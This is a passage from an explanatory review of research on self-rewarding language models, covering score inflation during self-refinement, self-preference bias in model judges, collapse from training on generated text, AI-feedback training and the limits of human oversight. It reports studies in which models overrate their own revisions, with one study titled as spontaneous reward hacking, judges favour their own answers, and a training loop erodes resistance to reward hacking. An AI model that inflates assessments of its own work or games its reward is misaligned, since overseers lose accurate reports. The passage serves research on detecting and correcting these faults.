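The models' scores for their own translations rose, but the student's scores showed no measurable improvement. In one case, the source sentence described mice that used to be diabetic, and GPT-4 wrote about rats that had developed the disease. Its two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but did not correct the reversed meaning. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

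Part of this inflation comes from the design of the loop. The software accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft, so the model's score could never fall, even if the scores were random. Picking the best of many samples has a similar effect. When LLaMA2-7B picked the translation it scored highest out of 32, instead of writing only one, its bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9. An unbiased but noisy judge would also show some inflation, because the top score tends to go to an answer that the judge has overrated. But selection can't explain why the models overrated their first drafts.

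Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic metric. The models seem to have improved how the text read but treated those improvements as corrections. They could correct errors when given accurate feedback. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved when a program with access to the correct translation marked the location and severity of each error.

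In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar split with college application essays. The same model was both author and judge for five rounds, using a human-written rubric with a 10-point scale. Human annotators rated each version without seeing the earlier ones. GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human ratings of its later essays went up.

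Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but scores from a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 indicate that the shared conversation contributed too. The copy had the same weights but saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, and its scores were close to the human ones. The gap between the model's scores and the human ratings was largest when author and judge saw the same three earlier drafts, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers of drafts. Starting each judgment in a new conversation is therefore an easy precaution.

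### Do judges favour their own answers?

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between news summaries without telling them who wrote each one. If two judges apply the same standard to the same pairs of summaries, the rates at which they prefer their own should add up to 100%. These models' rates added up to more than that.

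The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, and GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Models that were better at recognising their summaries also preferred them more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. The models were also unreliable judges, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

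A confused judge can look like a biased one. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it, and so may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's losing answer, and asked the judge again:

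excess = p(judge picks its own losing answer) − p(judge picks another model's losing answer)

If a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and another model's wrong answer 35% of the time, authorship can account for only 5 percentage points. The researchers repeated four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

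That average covers very different judges:

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own losing answer | Excess over the control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

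On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked an inferior summary less often when it was their own than when another model had written it. Each result is based on 59 to 173 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias after the correction, so better general judgment doesn't seem to remove it.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight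 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a difference near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

A measured bias near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of almost exactly zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders. The baseline also accounts only for how consistently a judge chooses, not for features of a model's answers, such as length, that most judges like. Some of the measured bias, in either direction, could come from such features.

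Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's sets on a 7-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's choices, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. But all ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled "your own selection" than to sets labeled "another language model", whoever had really chosen them, by about 0.4 points on average.

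*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also found self-preference on medical questions. Eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers to every question. With the models' names hidden, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect persisted without the scoring criteria, and revealing the models' names weakened it by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

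Every judge ranked the same answers, so a model couldn't appear biased just because it wrote better ones. But no doctor checked the rankings, so the result shows only that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, not that those rankings are wrong. A model that favors a particular treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly, even if it can't identify the answer as its own. Models probably had few such preferences about the story ingredients in Chae and colleagues' study, which may be why the bias disappeared there.

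The dispute matters most when someone uses a model to compare its own answers with those of other models. In a self-rewarding loop, the model wrote all the candidates, so a fixed bonus for its own work would cancel out. Its mistaken beliefs would still affect the ranking, as would a preference for predictable text, another explanation that Chae and colleagues cite. If the judge approves a wrong answer, training reinforces it whether the approval came from a bias toward its own work or from a mistaken belief.

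The problem extends to loops in which the model also writes the test material. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation and then grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first. The bias shrank but remained when an independent metric replaced the models' grades, which suggests that the models wrote texts suited to their own strengths. Selecting more varied texts only partly reduced the bias.

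### Remedies for biased judges

Hiding the authors' names is easy, and the effect of Chae and colleagues' labels is a good reason to do it, but a judge may still recognise its own style. Mahbub and Feng (2026) therefore disguised the answers in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models answered questions about long passages and judged one another's answers and reasoning. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to choose it when it was wrong.

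A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge first paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. Without a difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. There may also have been less bias to remove in this task than it seemed. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three judges on the same kind of question, only Llama-4-Scout still showed self-preference.

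A judge can also criticise its own verdict and then decide again. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models and seven biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for the answer listed first. Self-criticism improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 points. This looks much better than most results for intrinsic self-correction, perhaps because the prompt named the bias to look for. A general request to look for "any systematic bias" also helped Claude Opus 4.6 on five of the seven biases, though usually by less.

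Self-preference was not among the seven biases, so the experiment doesn't show that self-criticism corrects it. To check whether the critic favored its own verdicts, the researchers described the same verdict to Claude Opus 4.6 either as its own or as another model's. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. For fabricated citations, warning the judge before it decided corrected 62 of the 106 verdicts that Claude had got wrong, while self-criticism afterward corrected 28. The critic often identified a citation as fake but still called the verdict unbiased.

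Breaking the judgment into parts also helps. Yang and colleagues had the more biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of these five comparisons deciding the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

Changing the judge's internal states has a stronger but less precise effect. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a fixed vector to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states while it judged summaries. The best version reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the model had wrongly preferred itself, but also 47% of those in which the model had rightly preferred itself and half of those in which it had rightly preferred the other model. Fine-tuning on labelled verdicts corrected 49% of the biased verdicts and disturbed 11% and 8% of the two kinds of correct verdicts, respectively. Adding a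 reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected none of the biased verdicts.

Another option is to use a different model as judge, but a closely related one may not be neutral. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

### When bad scores damage the judge

In self-rewarding training, a wrong score changes the weights that will produce the next score. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied this feedback in Self-Rewarding Language Models and CREAM. They measured *self-reward fidelity*, the agreement between the model's scores and those of an *oracle*, a trusted standard, on answers that the model currently writes:

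fidelity = average of (1 − |oracle's score − model's score|)

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. If they can only be 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers on which the model and the oracle agree. GPT-5 was the oracle and also measured answer quality.

To find out how much fidelity the loop needs, the researchers took Llama-3.1-8B, trained it to give safe answers, and deliberately reversed some of its correct scores. The starting model had an answer quality of 89.9%. The table shows the change after three rounds:

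| Correct scores reversed | Initial fidelity | Change in answer quality, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 10% | about 76% | −6.1 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 |

Training changed from helping to hurting at a fidelity between 80.6% and 76%. The turning point was different for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, so these figures are not a general safety threshold. Fidelity also depends on how many answers are good to begin with. The oracle approved about 90% of the starting model's answers, so a judge that approved everything would have had a fidelity of about 90%, higher than the model's own 84.8%, but would have provided no preference pairs to learn from.

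A second experiment separated the direct harm of wrong scores from the harm done by a deteriorating judge. Two runs shared the same first update, after which one let the judge change along with the policy and the other kept the judge frozen. At an initial fidelity of 72.1%, the first update lowered answer quality by about half a point. By the third round, quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with the changing judge but only 0.1 points with the frozen one, so nearly all the damage came from feedback between the judge and the policy. At an initial fidelity of 17.0%, the further falls were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

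The mathematics of a single small update explains how this can happen. The change in the judge's loss is approximately

change in judging loss ≈ −η × (g_judge · g_answer)

Here η is the step size, g_judge is the gradient of the judging loss, and g_answer is the gradient that training uses to improve the answers. When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the update also improves the judge. If wrong scores distort g_answer so much that the product becomes negative, the update makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for one step, but not that the errors must build up over many rounds.

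The loop could also fail without anyone altering the scores. When the researchers manipulated only the training prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to between 32% and 40% in three rounds. But it also fell to 45.4% with ordinary prompts, so most of the decline would have happened without the manipulation. Larger models declined only with manipulated prompts.

The proposed defence, Projection Decoupling Defense, tries to let the policy learn without disturbing the judge:

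1. Before training, the software samples 16 questions and the model's answers to them.
2. At the start of each round, it computes how changes in the weights would affect the model's verdict on each of the 16 answers.
3. During training, it finds the part of each update that would alter those verdicts and removes half of it.

In symbols, the new update is

ĝ = g − α × Q(Qᵀg)

where g is the original update, the columns of Q span the directions that affect the verdicts, and α is 0.5. If an update would move the weights by 4 units along those directions and 3 units across them, the defence reduces the 4 to 2 and keeps the 3.

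With manipulated prompts, the defence raised final answer quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points in training with Self-Rewarding Language Models. With ordinary prompts, it lowered the three stronger models' scores by at most 0.3 points and raised Llama-3.2-3B from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting level. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 86.6%, ended one set of manipulated runs at 81.7% with the defence and 79.4% with a frozen judge. Removing random directions instead of the chosen ones left it at 66.2%, so the choice of directions matters.

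The defence limits how much the judge changes but can't correct a judge that is wrong from the start. Freezing the judge has the same limit, and over longer training the policy can learn to exploit the frozen judge, as it did with self-certainty rewards. Measuring fidelity also requires an oracle, so people running a loop without outside labels can't detect when it is approaching the turning point.

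### Narrowing from training on generated text

Confidence rewards can cause collapse by repeatedly favouring the same answers. Training on generated text can also reduce variety, even without a reward. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes the usual experiment, which follows a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Researchers fine-tune a model on human text and have it write continuations. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations, have the new model write the next set, and repeat.

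Rare material disappears first. If one reply in 100 is humorous, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on such a sample would have no examples of humour to learn from. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), models trained repeatedly on data truncated in this way lose the richness of the original data and can eventually fail completely.

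A simple calculation shows the effect of sampling alone. Suppose a model reproduces the exact mix of replies in its training data, and let variety be the chance that two randomly chosen replies are of different kinds. If each round replaces the data with n new samples, then on average

variety after t rounds = starting variety × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples per round, 63% of the variety is gone after 100 rounds. If each round instead adds its samples to the original data, round t removes only a fraction 1 / (n(t + 1)²) of the remaining variety, because the new samples make up a shrinking share of the data. The total loss then stays below 0.7%, however many rounds follow. Real models can lose variety faster or slower than this because they also generalise and may favour their most likely phrases.

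Experiments support the distinction. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) describes sequences of language models, each trained from scratch on output from earlier ones. The models tended to collapse when generated text replaced the original text in each generation, while adding generated text to the original avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs. The generated text eventually exceeds the original as it accumulates, so the original doesn't have to remain the majority to prevent collapse.

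Other researchers set stricter conditions. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses training on a mix of original data and the previous model's output, and concludes that the mix should contain considerably less generated data than original data. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small share of generated data can induce collapse. Researchers may disagree partly about what counts as collapse, since an error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would be with human text alone. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains, and how the sample size changes.

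Filtering generated text can speed up the loss of variety if the filter favours too narrow a range of examples. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organisations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records. Each organisation selects generated data by comparing it with its own incomplete records. This selection kept examples that resembled the local data and discarded rare ones that mattered elsewhere. The researchers proved that this accelerates collapse, and they reduced the loss of variety by building a shared reference from several organisations without exchanging the raw records. A model that selects its own training text could have the same problem if its judge undervalues unusual but good answers. Keeping the original data would preserve examples of such answers, but a reward could still make the model less likely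 to produce them.

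## What do outside signals still add?

Keeping the original human text in the training data slows the loss of variety, but it doesn't show a model which of its answers are good. To measure how much outside judgments add, an experiment must change only the source of the judgments and keep the model, the prompts and the amount of training the same. Intuitor's comparison with known answers came close to such an experiment in mathematics, where correctness is easy to establish. For summaries and conversations, the usual standard is human preference, so researchers have replaced human labels with labels from a model and asked people to judge the results.

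### AI labels in place of human labels

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the labelling that people do in RLHF. Constitutional AI mixed the two kinds of label, but Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept them separate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had Google's PaLM 2 L compare the same pairs. To reduce the effect of order, they had the model compare each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels. The policy in both cases was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model.

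People then ranked the trained models' answers without knowing their source:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a model of the policy's size, preferred to the starting model | 68% | – |
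| Direct scoring by a model of the policy's size, preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

Training on AI labels worked as well as training on human labels, except on harmlessness, where AI labels did better. People who rated each reply separately judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both together was no better than training on human labels alone.

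In the first three rows, PaLM 2 L had far more capacity than the policy it helped to train. When PaLM 2 XS did the labelling instead, the preference for the trained model fell from 71% to 68%, which was not a significant difference. Yet the small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. The less accurate labels may have done little harm because a reward model trained on many labels can average out random mistakes.

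The method in the last row doesn't use a reward model. Instead, a fixed labelling model rates each new reply from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. On helpful dialogue, the labelling model was an exact copy of the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, about as often as they preferred the one trained on human labels. This is good evidence that a model's own judgments can improve its conversation, at least when the labelling model stays fixed.

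### Gains from a stronger critic

RLAIF often gets its feedback from a better model than the one that wrote the training examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested how much of the improvement this explains. They fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to user prompts, then trained them with DPO on GPT-4's preferences. The DPO step raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points.

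The researchers then fine-tuned the base models on GPT-4's answers instead, with no preference training. This matched or beat the two-step method for every base model, and adding GPT-4's preferences gave little or no gain. GPT-4 also judged the final comparisons, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback had therefore come from the difference in quality between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

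A small simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why. The student's typical answer is near the 40th percentile, and the stronger model's is near the 80th. Preference labels can only rank answers the student writes, so even when the labels are correct, a student trained on them does much worse than one that copies the stronger model.

Lee and colleagues' results on summaries may have a similar explanation. Their starting model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The examples therefore left plenty of room for improvement, whether people or an AI supplied the labels. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their own conclusion to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, so their preferences can reflect a higher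 standard than their examples.

A self-rewarding model has no critic stronger than itself. Lee and colleagues found that a model can still improve when an exact copy of it judges its outputs, but Sharma and colleagues' results show that this gain is easy to overestimate from experiments in which GPT-4 is the judge.

Later reviews repeat the favourable result, with more caveats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue, but treats a model's preferences as a biased stand-in for people's. Unlike random mistakes, bias doesn't average out. If a labeller picks the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a model trained on a million of those labels will reliably learn that preference. The review describes recent work on correcting plentiful AI labels with a small amount of good human data. A book with the same main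 title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how AI feedback has since spread from preference labels to evaluation and to rubric-based rewards for tasks with no checkable answer.

### Logic puzzles with and without the answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison using Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

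A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution repeatedly. With a threshold of 60%, the software labelled a solution right if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and wrong if at least 60% rejected it. It discarded the rest and used DPO to train the model on pairs of one solution labelled right and one labelled wrong. In a second version, the model revised rejected solutions, and each pair contained a rejected solution and an approved revision. The oracle version used the known answers to label solutions. All the models in the table trained only on puzzles with two or three people.

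| Model and test puzzles | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, all (2–8 people) | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B, all | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B, all | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| 1B, 6–8 people | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 4B, 6–8 people | 10.3% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| 12B, 6–8 people | 24.4% | 26.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

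The 4B model's accuracy rose by 31.2% in relative terms, about 62% of the gain from known answers. With revisions, the 12B model achieved about 87% of the gain from known answers and did slightly better on the hardest puzzles. The 1B model barely changed, and its 8.4% was the best result from four thresholds. The other three left it between 5.6% and 6.5%, below where it started. Someone without the answers would not have known which threshold to choose.

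More rounds helped the 4B model, but they also widened its gap to training with known answers. The next table adds a second round on puzzles with four or five people:

| First round | Second round | All puzzles | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Known answers | Own verdicts (best overall result) | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Own verdicts | Known answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |
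| Known answers | Known answers | 53.3% | 28.2% |

Using known answers in the first round added nothing if the second round also used them. After a self-guided first round, using them in the second added 8.5 points. The model could apparently judge the easy puzzles well enough to train without known answers, but needed them for the harder ones. This is a reason to save a limited supply of checked answers for difficult problems late in training.

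Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points, but the 13-point figure compares one self-guided round with two rounds that used known answers. With one round each, the gap is 5.9 points. They also found that self-guided training raised accuracy on the first attempt but left the chance of success within 32 attempts largely unchanged, as the sharpening account predicts.

The gains were smaller when the training problems had no easily checked answers. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and open-ended science questions. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on word problems with tables, and fell by 0.2 points on GSM8K. Because the training prompts had no known answers, the researchers couldn't measure how much of this shortfall came from poor judging.

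### Small amounts of outside guidance

Some methods ask the model to invent its own problems as well. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, with a majority vote serving as the correct answer. The question writer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for repetition, where p is the share of attempts that count as correct. The reward is highest when the other copy succeeds half the time. Absolute Zero is similar but uses coding tasks and a Python interpreter to check them, so its signal comes from outside.

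*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds a little human data to R-Zero. The data is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The question writer is given up to five of these examples at a time, and the answering copy trains on a mixture of human and invented questions of medium difficulty. General-Reasoner, the supervised comparison, trained on the whole set. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

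| Model | Start | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero's training, scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than R-Zero with about 2,300 examples (1% of the full dataset) and 2.5 to 3.0 points higher with about 11,600 (5%). These gains probably overstate the value of the examples, since R-Few also selects questions by difficulty and begins with a short phase of fine-tuning. Going from 1% to 5% changes only the amount of data, and it added 0.8 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The larger model's lead over General-Reasoner comes entirely from one competition test, AMC, and the two are almost level on the other eight tests.

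In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model answers each prompt once. The small model then ranks its own attempts, using that answer as an example of a good response. For 1,000 prompts with eight attempts each, the stronger model writes 1,000 answers instead of judging 8,000 attempts.

Outside guidance can also protect qualities that the loop doesn't reward. *ANCHOR* adds a separate supervisor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to R-Zero and Absolute Zero. The supervisor reviews the invented tasks, the reasoning, the answers and the results of checking them. It points out errors and risks without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the system prompt for the next step. *ANCHOR* also tests a fixed prompt based on the same guidance, to separate the effect of this feedback from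 that of general advice.

| Model and measure | Before training | R-Zero | R-Zero with fixed prompt | R-Zero with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, successful attacks | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| 8B, successful attacks | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| 4B, resistance to reward hacking | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| 8B, resistance to reward hacking | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

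R-Zero nearly halved both models' resistance to reward hacking, and the supervisor restored most or all of it. The supervisor also reduced successful attacks by 3 to 4 points compared with the fixed prompt. Its effects on Absolute Zero's four models were smaller, with successful attacks falling by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Every reported resistance rate is a multiple of 1/41, so that test probably has only 41 cases. If so, the supervisor's 29-point lead over the fixed prompt on the 8B model is a difference of 12 cases. On all six models, average code and mathematics scores with the supervisor were within 2 points of those with the fixed prompt.

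The supervisor helped most by commenting on the results of checks, and more frequent reviews brought diminishing returns. An occasional outside review may therefore be enough to catch much of the drift, although the supervisor is also a language model and can miss things.

### Ratings from a model's own users

Companies usually improve an assistant after release by studying what its users liked. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the same. Ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, first spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. People then asked questions, saw answers from two unnamed assistants and voted for the better answer. In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its assistant, along with three more days and 500 GPU-hours to improve it.

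Eight of the ten assistants improved their ratings relative to a fixed reference, the assistant that NVIDIA, the base model's maker, had trained from it. The ratings adjust for length and formatting because the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes in the first stage. The median gain was 28 points, which would raise an assistant's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 54%.

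The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most, from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Another gained 98 points with almost no change in answer length. Two others lost 13 and 14 points. No agents received the extra time without the votes, so the experiment can't separate the value of human feedback from that of three more days of training.

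The benefits hardly extended to qualities that the votes didn't cover. Median benchmark progress, measured as a share of the gap between the base model and the reference, rose by only 2 percentage points. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points, but its score for giving harmful help on StrongREJECT, a safety test, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' first-stage instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and such a problem would seldom show up in ordinary conversations.

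In the first stage, a language model rated chat answers on the WildBench benchmark, and the resulting ranking of the ten assistants closely matched people's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A model can therefore be a good substitute for people for comparing chat assistants, though the match may be partly because both favored long answers.

### Judging work that is hard to check

Research proposals are harder to judge because no quick test can show which idea will be fruitful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then change their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that had high-confidence labels and scores differing by at least two points out of five.

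Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points on 92 independent pairs, so Fable 5 was less than two standard errors above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

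The human labels also took work to make, because estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion. Discussing the pairs and filtering for strong confidence raised it to 68%, and requiring a minimum score difference raised it further. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading. A single expert's first impression would therefore have been a weak signal too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so the result also depends on which proposals a judge compares.

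*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B approved nearly every proposal when given an ordinary prompt. It identified all the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. A self-rewarding loop whose judge approves nearly everything would have few rejected answers to learn from.

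Models can do useful research when outside tests exist. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The agents could try an idea, see its score and try again, whereas a judge of proposals has to predict the outcome.

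### What people still supply

The table lists the anchors and other outside inputs of the main self-guided methods, with Absolute Zero for contrast.

| Method | What the model computes | Anchor and other outside inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | Difference between two predictions | Description of the unwanted trait, strength setting |
| Self-Refine | Critiques and revisions | Instructions, worked examples, limit of four rounds |
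| Constitutional AI | Critiques, revisions and comparisons for harm | Sixteen principles per stage, human-written prompts, human comparisons for helpfulness |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Scores for its answers | Human-written answers, human rankings, rubric, separate prompt writer, Claude 2's comparisons to help decide when to stop |
| Direct scoring (Lee and colleagues) | Scores from a frozen copy | Scoring instructions, prompts from a human preference dataset |
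| Intuitor | Self-certainty | Mathematics problems, training settings adjusted after early failures |
| TTRL | Majority vote | Questions with comparable final answers |
| U-OPSD | Majority vote and a solution that agrees with it | 30,000 problems, software that compares answers |
| R-Zero | Questions and majority votes | Formula for the right difficulty, penalty for repetition |
| Absolute Zero (mixed) | Coding tasks and solutions | Python interpreter that checks them |

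The written part of an anchor can be very short. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters label preferences under a principle as general as "best for humanity". The labelling model first answers the question, then criticises other answers by comparing them with its own. This saves people from writing detailed principles, but the model has to decide what the principle means in each case.

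People also choose the prompts, which determine what the model practises. Constitutional AI needed prompts that invited harm, because ordinary requests would have taught the model little about refusing. Tests similarly determine which failures people notice.

Deciding when to stop training is especially hard to leave to the model. Yang and colleagues envisage systems that evaluate and improve themselves once people have started them. But in the confidence experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, so stopping when the model's own score levelled off would have been too late. Even the GMAE experiments used known answers to choose when to stop. A small outside test set can help more with this decision than many extra training labels.

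When no person sees individual examples, oversight depends on averages, which can hide unfamiliar faults. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels. The two won equally often, but reading their summaries suggested different weaknesses. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Reading the summaries prompted a check of 70 examples, which was too small to confirm the pattern.

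Reading a small random sample of outputs helps with common faults but not with rare ones. If one output in 1,000 has a serious fault, a person who reads 100 has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Outside reviewers can do better by choosing examples on which two judges disagree or the model's confidence has changed sharply. They also have to understand what they read. Britain's AI Security Institute defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people can't judge it efficiently. When outputs are that hard to judge, a reviewer provides a useful signal only if they have the time, tools or discussion needed to reach a sound judgment.
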